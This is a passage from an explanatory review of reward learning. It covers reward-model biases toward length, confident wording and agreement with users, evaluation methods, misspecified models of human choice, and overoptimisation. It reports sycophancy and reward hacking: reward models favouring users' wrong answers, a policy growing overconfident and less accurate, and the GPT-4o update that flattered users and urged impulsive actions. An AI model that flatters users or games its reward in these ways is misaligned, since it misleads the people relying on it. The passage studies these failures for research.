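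One test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer and two versions of a correct one. The short versions averaged 171 words and the long versions 477. A reward model unaffected by length would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with either version. An older model did so much more often with the long version. Several newer models did so less often with the long version, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

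The models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, and all five scored incorrect answers higher when they were stated without doubt. The scores also depended on the order of the answer options and on resemblance to the writing of particular language models, though the effect of resemblance was usually weak (an average correlation of about 0.1).

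Agreement with the user was harder to attribute to other causes. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's answer when it was wrong | Favoured the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
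| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would have 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. People are probably right about much of what they say in most conversations, so agreement and correctness are correlated in the training data, just as hooting and safety were for the tray robot.

### Can engineers remove the misleading feature?

Fein and colleagues edited the reward models without retraining them. For length, they averaged the model's internal lists of numbers over long correct answers and over short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents length. They then removed the part of every response's list that lies along this direction.

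This reduced the biases for length and expressed doubt with little loss of accuracy. With the length correction, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. The models' representation of agreement apparently overlaps with useful information.

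Causal methods are meant to prevent the problem during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a response's representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't. Its rewards changed much less with the length of mathematical answers than other reward models' rewards did. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) introduced a correlation between correct answers and the phrase "Yes, you are right", and two versions of its causal method reduced the resulting tendency to agree. Both tests used features the researchers had named in advance. A method like this still needs a basis for deciding that hooting is irrelevant and near-collisions are relevant, and the nurse's first comparison provides none.

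Engineers can instead add training pairs that break the correlation, such as a long wrong answer paired with a short correct one. This is like asking the nurse about two safe trips with different amounts of hooting. It works only for correlations that someone has thought of.

Removing one misleading feature can also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with the leading Skywork reward model, subtracting a length penalty from the reward. They measured the trained model's accuracy and stated confidence on open-ended factual questions.

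| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that the penalty led the model to drop expressions of doubt first, since they add words and lower the reward model's score. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

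Lamparth and colleagues prove that this blind spot is general. They construct four cases with the same learned reward, correction, true reward and test data. Only the policy at the start of training differs. Any score calculated from the test data is therefore identical in all four, even if it uses the true reward. After training, the correction works cleanly in the first case, works but shifts another feature in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence about the trained policy to show that the method had removed one bias without strengthening another.

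### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can be very different from its accuracy on the behaviour the policy produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of responses, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. A model trained only on responses from a public dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was supposed to train. A model trained on the policy's own responses ranked 63% of the dataset's pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly.

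Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely when they score above the policy's average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the model ranks those responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure this by the variance of the reward over the policy's responses. They prove a lower bound on training time that is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

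To test this, they compressed the true reward so that it ranked responses the same way but had little variance on the policy's responses. Policies trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models with 59% to 66% accuracy on the same kind of responses. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Much of the negative correlation is probably due to the compressed reward, which they designed to make the point. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These results are for early training, and inaccurate rewards did more harm when training ran longer.

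Accuracy is more useful if the reward model only has to choose the best of several finished responses, a method called best-of-N sampling. A perfect ranking is then enough, because the sizes of the differences between rewards don't affect the choice.

### Comparing the trained policy with a good one

A more direct check is to train a policy on the learned reward and compare it with behaviour already known to be good. If the trained policy behaves worse, scoring both with the learned reward can show whether the reward or the training is at fault. If the trained policy scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the good behaviour scores higher, the training failed to find behaviour with a higher reward.

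For all their tasks, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and a policy trained on the true reward. In feeding, the learned reward gave the first policy 277 and the second 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129, so the learned reward rated the worse policy higher. The learned rewards for reaching and scratching were wrong in the same way. For the running robot with the largest dataset, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it 191 and the policy trained on the true reward 816. That learned reward was roughly right, and better training would probably have produced a better policy.

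The hospital could train its robot in a simulator and show the nurses its trips next to a porter's. If the nurses prefer the porter's trips but the learned reward scores the robot's higher, the engineers have found a mistake in the reward, and the nurses' comparisons would help to correct it. The check depends on a realistic simulator and on the nurses seeing enough of each trip to judge it.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

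When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, researchers can compare it with the learned one without training a policy. They can't just subtract one from the other, because potential shaping and changes of scale alter a reward's numbers without altering the best behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) sets it out, the calculation first converts each reward R to a standard form:

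C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. Shaping terms cancel in this expression. The distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their standard forms. This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The 2020 paper proves that a small distance limits how much true reward an optimal policy for the learned reward can lose. In its experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards would do, even in new environments.

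The distance between the true and learned rewards depends heavily on the distribution used to compute it. Suppose both rewards for the spoon's position depend only on where the spoon ends up. The distance between them is then 0 over positions in front of the mouth, 0.71 over positions spread evenly on both sides, and 1 over positions behind the head.

Tien and colleagues found the same problem in practice. For the feeding task, they compared a reward learned from perfect labels with one learned from the user who made occasional mistakes.

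| States used for the comparison | EPIC distance to the true reward, perfect labels | EPIC distance to the true reward, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| States in the comparison data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| States visited while training the policy | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The noisy reward looked better on the recorded states, although it led to worse behaviour. A larger network also looked closer to the true reward on the recorded states but was further from it on the states the policy visited. EPIC did correctly indicate a problem when the reward model couldn't observe the food. The EPIC distance on the recorded states was then 0.68, compared with 0.17 for a model with all the inputs.

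### Looking at what the reward responds to

A saliency map shows how much the learned reward would change if each input changed slightly. Engineers calculate it at every moment of a trajectory, without needing the true reward or new labels. For the feeding robot, the reward's response to the spoon's position should change sign when the spoon passes the mouth. In Tien and colleagues' map, it stayed positive throughout, which shows that the learned reward is wrong.

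Engineers also need to know how much each input can vary. In the reaching task, the reward responded only slightly to joint speed, so the map alone might have looked harmless. But the trained policy produced a very wide range of speeds, so the slight response had a large effect. For the tray robot, a map would show a bonus for hooting, which anyone in the hospital could see was wrong. The method is less helpful when the inputs are pixels or words, because no single pixel or word has an obvious correct effect on the reward.

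### How well do benchmarks predict results?

Developers of language models often start from a published reward model, chosen by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

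They then checked whether the benchmark scores predicted how well the reward models worked in use. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, where the score was much less informative. Low scores were a sign of poor reward models, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they and the policy came from different starting models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model.

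The link between predicting choices well and producing good results is weaker for personal rewards. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with their ranking by results when used for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, it was 0.09 for best-of-N, and 0.03 and 0.14 for reinforcement learning.

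Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so the reasons can be tested as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy was only weakly related to how well the trained policies performed. A score that also considered whether the reasons were sound correlated at 0.947 with policy performance on HelpSteer3. A misidentified reward model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason, so checking the reasons is sensible, at least for models whose written reasons reflect how they reach the verdict.

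Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction to a reward model by checking the behaviour it produces from at least two different starting policies. They also recommend that developers report changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user, as well as correctness. These tests will miss changes in any feature that nobody measures.

### When almost any reward would do

Good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is good either. Shin and colleagues took 17 standard offline reinforcement learning tasks and replaced every reward in each dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward. On 12 of the tasks, performance fell little or not at all.

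| Task and record | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium-quality record | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Running robot, medium-quality record | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Running robot, expert record | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Medium maze, trips to random places | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The main reason is that offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because they can't test anything else. The algorithm behind these figures, advantage-weighted regression, trains a policy to copy recorded actions and gives each action a weight of exp((R − V)/β). R is the total reward that followed the action, V is the total expected from that state, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. If all rewards are zero, R and V are both zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm just copies the record.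 The resulting policy is competent if the recorded behaviour was, but the maze record consists of trips to random places, and copying those doesn't take the agent to the goal.

A constant reward can also carry information, because a positive constant favours longer attempts and a negative one favours shorter attempts. If an attempt ends when the hopping robot falls over, a positive constant favours the actions that keep it upright.

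The result of the control depends on the algorithm. On another record of the running robot, advantage-weighted regression scored 3,935 with a constant reward and 4,138 with the true reward. With conservative Q-learning, the scores were 1,145 and 5,603. Researchers should therefore run the control with the algorithm they intend to use. If the hospital's record contains only careful trips by porters, a robot trained offline may deliver trays safely whatever the nurses' answers were, so its good behaviour would be no evidence that the reward fitted to those answers is right.

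## What if people's behaviour does not show what they want?

A learned reward will be systematically wrong if people don't choose the way the engineers assume in their formula. Even plentiful, varied data can't fix this, because the engineers are misinterpreting it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that engineers have to assume some link between what people want and what they choose. Engineers usually assume that people pick better options more often, but people also look only a short way ahead, overlook options and act on false beliefs.

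### A short-sighted walker

Suppose a woman sets out each evening for a park 20 minutes away. After two minutes she passes a doughnut kiosk, and she has time for either a doughnut or the park, but not both. Looking back, she would value the park at 5 and the doughnut at 2. But at the kiosk she thinks only a few minutes ahead, so she compares a doughnut worth 2 with a stretch of pavement worth 0. If she is otherwise noisily rational, she stops at the kiosk on 88% of evenings.

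An engineer who fits the Boltzmann model to the woman's routes assumes that she compares the kiosk with the park. An 88% preference for the kiosk corresponds to a reward difference of 2, so the fitted reward is 2 higher for the kiosk than for the park, although her true reward is 3 higher for the park. A navigation app that maximised the fitted reward would take her to the kiosk every evening. If the kiosk moved to the far side of the park, the app would take her through the park to reach it.

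An engineer who knew how far ahead she looks would instead conclude from the same routes that a doughnut is worth 2 more to her than walking on, and that the routes don't show how much she values the park.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many biases by taking an ideal planner and changing one part of its calculation, such as how far ahead it plans, the probability it assigns to good outcomes, or how heavily it weighs losses. A learner then inferred the reward from the planner's behaviour. When the learner treated a biased planner as noisily rational, its estimate of the reward could be worse than its initial guess.

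In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed people were noisily rational. Some simulated people were short-sighted because they ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others because they gave later rewards steadily less weight. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

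### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than ideal behaviour if the learner knows the bias. The short-sighted walker's route reveals whether she likes doughnuts, whereas a perfectly far-sighted walker would go to the park whether the doughnut was worth 2 or nothing.

They tested this in a driving simulator with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged into traffic under some rewards and left the road to overtake under others. After watching the far-sighted driver, the learner gave the true reward a probability of about 25% (a geometric average), no better than guessing. After watching the short-sighted driver, it gave the true reward about 50%.

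In small random environments, seven of eight types of biased or noisy planner were more informative than the ideal planner at some strength of the bias or noise. The exception was the planner with a distorted sense of gains and losses.

These experiments used only simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward to check the answer against. The benefit also depends on a precise model of the bias, which engineers rarely have, so the learner's poor performance when it assumed the wrong model is more relevant to most projects.

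### Options that the person never had

Engineers will also misread a person's choice if they are wrong about which options he considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping catches his eye. He never notices the cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes he considered both will infer that he likes bright wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

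In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a porter steers the tray robot during visiting hours, when crowds block the quick routes. He has only two possible trips, and neither saves any time. One involves two near-collisions and the other three, so he takes the first. The engineers don't know about the crowds, so they think he could have saved four minutes with no near-collisions, or two minutes with one. The table shows the reward they would fit, with the same regularisation as in earlier examples.

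| Options that the engineers assume | Weight on minutes saved | Penalty for a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| His two real options | 0 | 1.63 |
| His two real options and the two better trips | −1.75 | 1.22 |
| The trip he took and the two better trips | −1.16 | −0.58 |

In the last row, the porter's trip is the slowest on the list and has the most near-collisions. The fit can make his choice likely only by rewarding delays and near-collisions, so a robot trained on this reward would dawdle and bump into people. In the middle row, the list includes the trip with three near-collisions, which he avoided. Including that trip makes the penalty on near-collisions positive again, but the weight on minutes is still badly wrong.

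Freedman and colleagues measured how often it matters when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. In four simulated grids with patches of lava, a simulated person chose the best route from a random set of options, while the robot assumed a different random set. They sorted the mismatches into five types, ran 24 trials of each, and compared the robot with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type, so a wrong list often did no harm. The average loss was at most 0.23 for four of the types. It was 2.06 for the type in the last row of the table, where the person lacks the best option and the robot's list leaves out some of the options the person does have. The largest loss for that type was 24.7.

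They advise assuming too many options rather than too few, and note that if a person picks something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and switch to a safe default. They acknowledge that random sets of options are not realistic. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which seems a natural habit, and the loss was 0.67.

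### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so engineers need to know whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question.

One discouraging proof concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. It shows that, for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of human behaviour, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the fitted one. The error is more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two rewards.

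The proof constructs such a person by changing the model only at the recorded actions. Suppose the record contains a single steering angle, and people with one unusual reward choose angles within a trillionth of the range around it a billion times as often as the model predicts. Those angles still make up only about one in a thousand of their actions, so their behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But the recorded angle is now overwhelming evidence for the unusual reward, and an engineer who uses the ordinary model will miss that evidence.

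Nobody steers like that, and Hong and colleagues say so. Their encouraging result rules out such people by requiring log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward weight, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least *c*. Roughly, once an increase in the weight has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. If both the person and the model satisfy this condition, then

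average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

Halving the model's divergence from the person therefore halves the bound on the reward error. The bound is weak when behaviour hardly changes with the reward, because *c* is then small.

Ordinary behaviour can violate log-concavity. For example, as a porter grows more worried about near-collisions, he might first stop using the back corridor and then, when he is very worried, return to it but walk slowly. Hong and colleagues give their own simple navigation example in which the condition fails.

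They also prove that a small error in the assumed discount rate leads to a small divergence, but the constants in their bound are large. With four possible actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound guarantees only that the divergence is below 400. For comparison, the divergence of a 90–10 choice from a coin toss is 0.37.

Their experiments were more reassuring than these constants. In simulated grids, the demonstrators either underestimated the risk of slipping in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, some misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning to play. In every case, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the learned reward.

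They then recorded ten real people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers gradually mixed the imitation policy into a model of a near-optimal player, and the reward error fell as the model came closer to the imitation policy.

These results are limited evidence about real projects, because the learner had to find only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer. A hospital that changes its model of porters can't be sure that the change is an improvement. The results are also compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, whose biased planners were often far from noisily rational.

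### What the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly when behaviour can depart from each of the three usual models without harming the inferred reward, assuming unlimited demonstrations. The maximum causal entropy model, in the last row, describes someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied.

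| Assumed model | When the learned reward has the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right and the person sometimes takes each of the best actions | Never guaranteed |
| Noisily rational (Boltzmann) | If people take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | If the only mistake is in β, which sets how reliably people choose |
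| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If the only mistake is in the size of the bonus for variety |

The middle row shows that the most common model can still work when a porter's errors follow almost any pattern, as long as he takes the best action in each situation most often. The short-sighted walker doesn't meet this condition, because she usually stops at the kiosk, which isn't her best action.

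None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate found the result about discount rates surprising, since engineers often choose the rate fairly arbitrarily. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), cites extensive research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, in which case no constant rate would be correct.

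These conditions are strict because they require the best policies to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to usually give nearly correct policies, which is consistent with Hong and colleagues' experiments.

### How people judge a clip

Learning from comparisons also depends on a model of how people choose. The usual formula assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and ignore what happens before and after. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is about to hit a wall. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

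Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best ones. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the agent could still earn from that point. Suppose the tray robot is ten steps from the ward and each step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the ward, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The regret of the first is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the regret of the second is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret formula therefore predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time.

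To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small gains and losses along the way. The workers learned these values as sums of money and practised the game so that they would know the true reward. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or who preferred hitting a sheep, 50 people and 1,812 comparisons remained.

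They gave each formula the true reward, adjusted only its scale, and measured how well it predicted answers that they had held out.

| Formula | Average loss | Equivalent probability for each actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret was better, but neither formula predicted people's answers well. (Some people answered that two clips were equally good, which limits how low the loss can go.)

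The difference mattered most for small datasets. The researchers split the answers into groups and learned a reward from each. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret formula led to near-optimal policies more often, although the advantage was not statistically significant for the smallest groups. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal policies. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward formula. Without those comparisons, it produced policies that were worse than acting at random.

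### False beliefs

Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that people know which decisions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers clips in which it moves left. A learner that knows the grid's real layout and uses the regret formula will conclude that she values something on the left.

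They propose scoring a clip by its summed reward plus the person's estimate of what will follow, and learning both the reward and the estimate from the comparisons. The mistaken belief then shows up as a high estimate for the left edge, and the reward stays correct. They prove that this works even when the beliefs are false, as long as people judge each clip by imagining how it would continue, and do so consistently. It also works if people just add up the rewards.

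The method might help with the porter who avoids the lift because he overestimates the queue. But the learner also has to estimate a second function from the same answers, which is a serious drawback with a few dozen comparisons.

### Getting people to choose as the model assumes

Engineers can try to get people to follow the formula instead of changing it to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, taught them to calculate it, or only changed the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to add up rewards, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to use regret.

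| Method | Target formula | People in each group | Did choices fit the formula better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Summed reward | 39 to 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the numbers | Regret | 42 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the formula | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No |
| Teach the formula | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
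| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column comes from comparing performance curves by eye, not a statistical test. Showing the numbers is also impractical because it requires the true reward. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people. Even so, in that new game, the untrained group's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward.

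When people were taught the summed-reward formula, their choices fitted it better, but the learned reward was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the formula, which predicts the same choices whether or not a constant is added to the reward at every step. Getting people to follow a formula doesn't help if their answers leave out what the learner needs. The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to encourage a third formula significantly shifted people towards the regret formula.

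One objection to this approach is that it changes the data without improving anyone's understanding of what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people's goals determine their answers, not the goals themselves. They could check this because they had taught everyone the goal, but nobody can check it for a nurse's own preferences. Suppose she dislikes a fast trip because the robot ends it parked across a fire door. If the hospital asks only about immediate outcomes, she may ignore where the robot parked. Her answers would then fit the formula better but show less of what she wants.

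The reply is that no question is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work that treats preference labels as survey answers, which depend on how the question is asked, and evidence that people change their answers when they believe they will be used to train an AI system. If every question influences people, it seems better to know in which direction. That is a good reason to test the wording before a labelling project begins, but it doesn't help with behaviour that has already happened or with users who can't be trained.

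### Ratings from chatbot users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025). OpenAI also admitted that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

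A thumbs-up shows how an answer feels when the user reads it, but the effects of bad advice may appear weeks later. If engineers treat the rating as a considered judgement, the reward model they fit will give higher scores to answers that are pleasant to read.

The case does not isolate the effect of user ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

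The company's checks failed. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because trials with users went well. Those trials measured users' immediate reactions, so they had the same bias as the ratings, just as the nurses' test answers missed the same things as the ward-door camera.

### What feeds show and what users say they want

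Social media companies rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or share. This predicted engagement serves as a learned reward, and it is again an assumption that engagement reflects what people want.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Twitter. The experiment, run with active users in the United States in February 2023, compared the posts that the ranking algorithm chose with a timeline that showed the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

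The researchers also ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, which reduced the amplification of angry and hostile posts. But Pandey and Milli, two members of the team, write that this ranking might reinforce echo chambers. They add that the experiment had only twenty posts per user to rank, so it may have missed civil posts from the other side that users would have welcomed.

Studies published in 2026 suggest that the problem has continued since Twitter became X. Stanford (2026) describes how researchers scored the posts in people's feeds on a standard scale of human values and compared the scores with each user's own values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to enter the algorithm's feed than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people looking for content that fits their values but reacting to content that offends them. An algorithm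 that counts an angry reply as a sign of interest will therefore treat a dislike as a preference, much like the robot that learned to seek out near-collisions. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the effect was stronger for people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that are unclear.

Another experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed with fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from extremely active users. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed the participants every week. Northwestern (2026) reports that the third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts and that people enjoyed the platform as much as before. They didn't seem to need the toxic posts to enjoy the platform, even if they had been clicking on them. But the third feed relied on the researchers'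 view of what makes a good conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what users would choose for themselves.

### More of the same behaviour

These companies have records of behaviour from millions of people, but more data of the same kind makes a biased estimate more precise without making it more accurate. The walker's true reward for the kiosk is 3 below the park's, but the Boltzmann model estimates that it is higher. The table gives the typical 95% interval for the fitted difference, calculated with the usual large-sample formula.

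| Evenings recorded | Fitted advantage of the kiosk over the park |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Every interval excludes the true value of −3. A pessimistic policy does not help, because it only guards against rewards inside the interval. A small dataset has a slight advantage because its wide interval discourages overconfidence. Regularisation also keeps a reward fitted to little data closer to its starting point.

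A small amount of a different kind of evidence can expose the bias. Suppose the app also asks the walker on 20 mornings what she would rather have done the evening before. If she answers according to her true reward, she will choose the kiosk about once. Her answers would then differ so much from her routes that 20 of them are enough to show that the Boltzmann model is wrong for at least one of the two sources.

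The engineers can see this only if they keep the two sources apart. If they pool the 20 answers with 1,000 recorded evenings, the kiosk's fitted advantage falls only from 2 to about 1.9. A hospital with a small budget could also ask its nurses to judge some trips twice, once from the recording and once a day later, when they know how the patients fared. If the two sets of answers differ in a consistent direction, collecting more answers won't show which set is closer to what the staff want. Someone at the hospital has to decide, and the later answers are probably the better choice when the harm from a bad trip takes time to appear.

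## How far can an agent safely optimise a reward learned from limited data?

An agent can usually gain some true reward by optimising a reward learned from limited data, but past some point the true reward stops rising and often falls. Pushing a policy past that point is called overoptimisation. More comparisons move the point further away, but slowly. In the most recent theory, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit on the agent's gain by only about 27%. Several safeguards help, but none has removed the problem in every test.

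### Choosing the highest score also chooses errors

Suppose the tray robot considers 100 possible trips and takes the one with the highest learned reward. The true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen trip scores about 3.5 but is truly worth about 1.8. A trip can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it, and here both contribute equally to the score. With a less accurate model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the chosen trip scores higher, at about 5.6, but is worth less, at about 1.1.

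With bell-shaped errors like these, the true reward keeps rising as the search widens, though more and more slowly. But it can fall if the errors are rare and very large. Suppose a second reward model scores 999 trips in 1,000 exactly right and gives the other one a 10, although it is worth 0.

| Trips to choose from | Bell-shaped errors: learned reward | Bell-shaped errors: true reward | Rare large errors: true reward |
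|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

On randomly chosen pairs of trips, the second model ranks 99.9% correctly and the first 75%. The second is also better for choosing among 100 trips. With 10,000 trips it is useless, because the search almost always finds one of its mistakes.

The true reward can also fall when errors in the learned reward grow as the policy moves away from the data, as with the hooting tray robot and the spoon that went past the mouth.

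### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect systematically. Using people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold reward changed.

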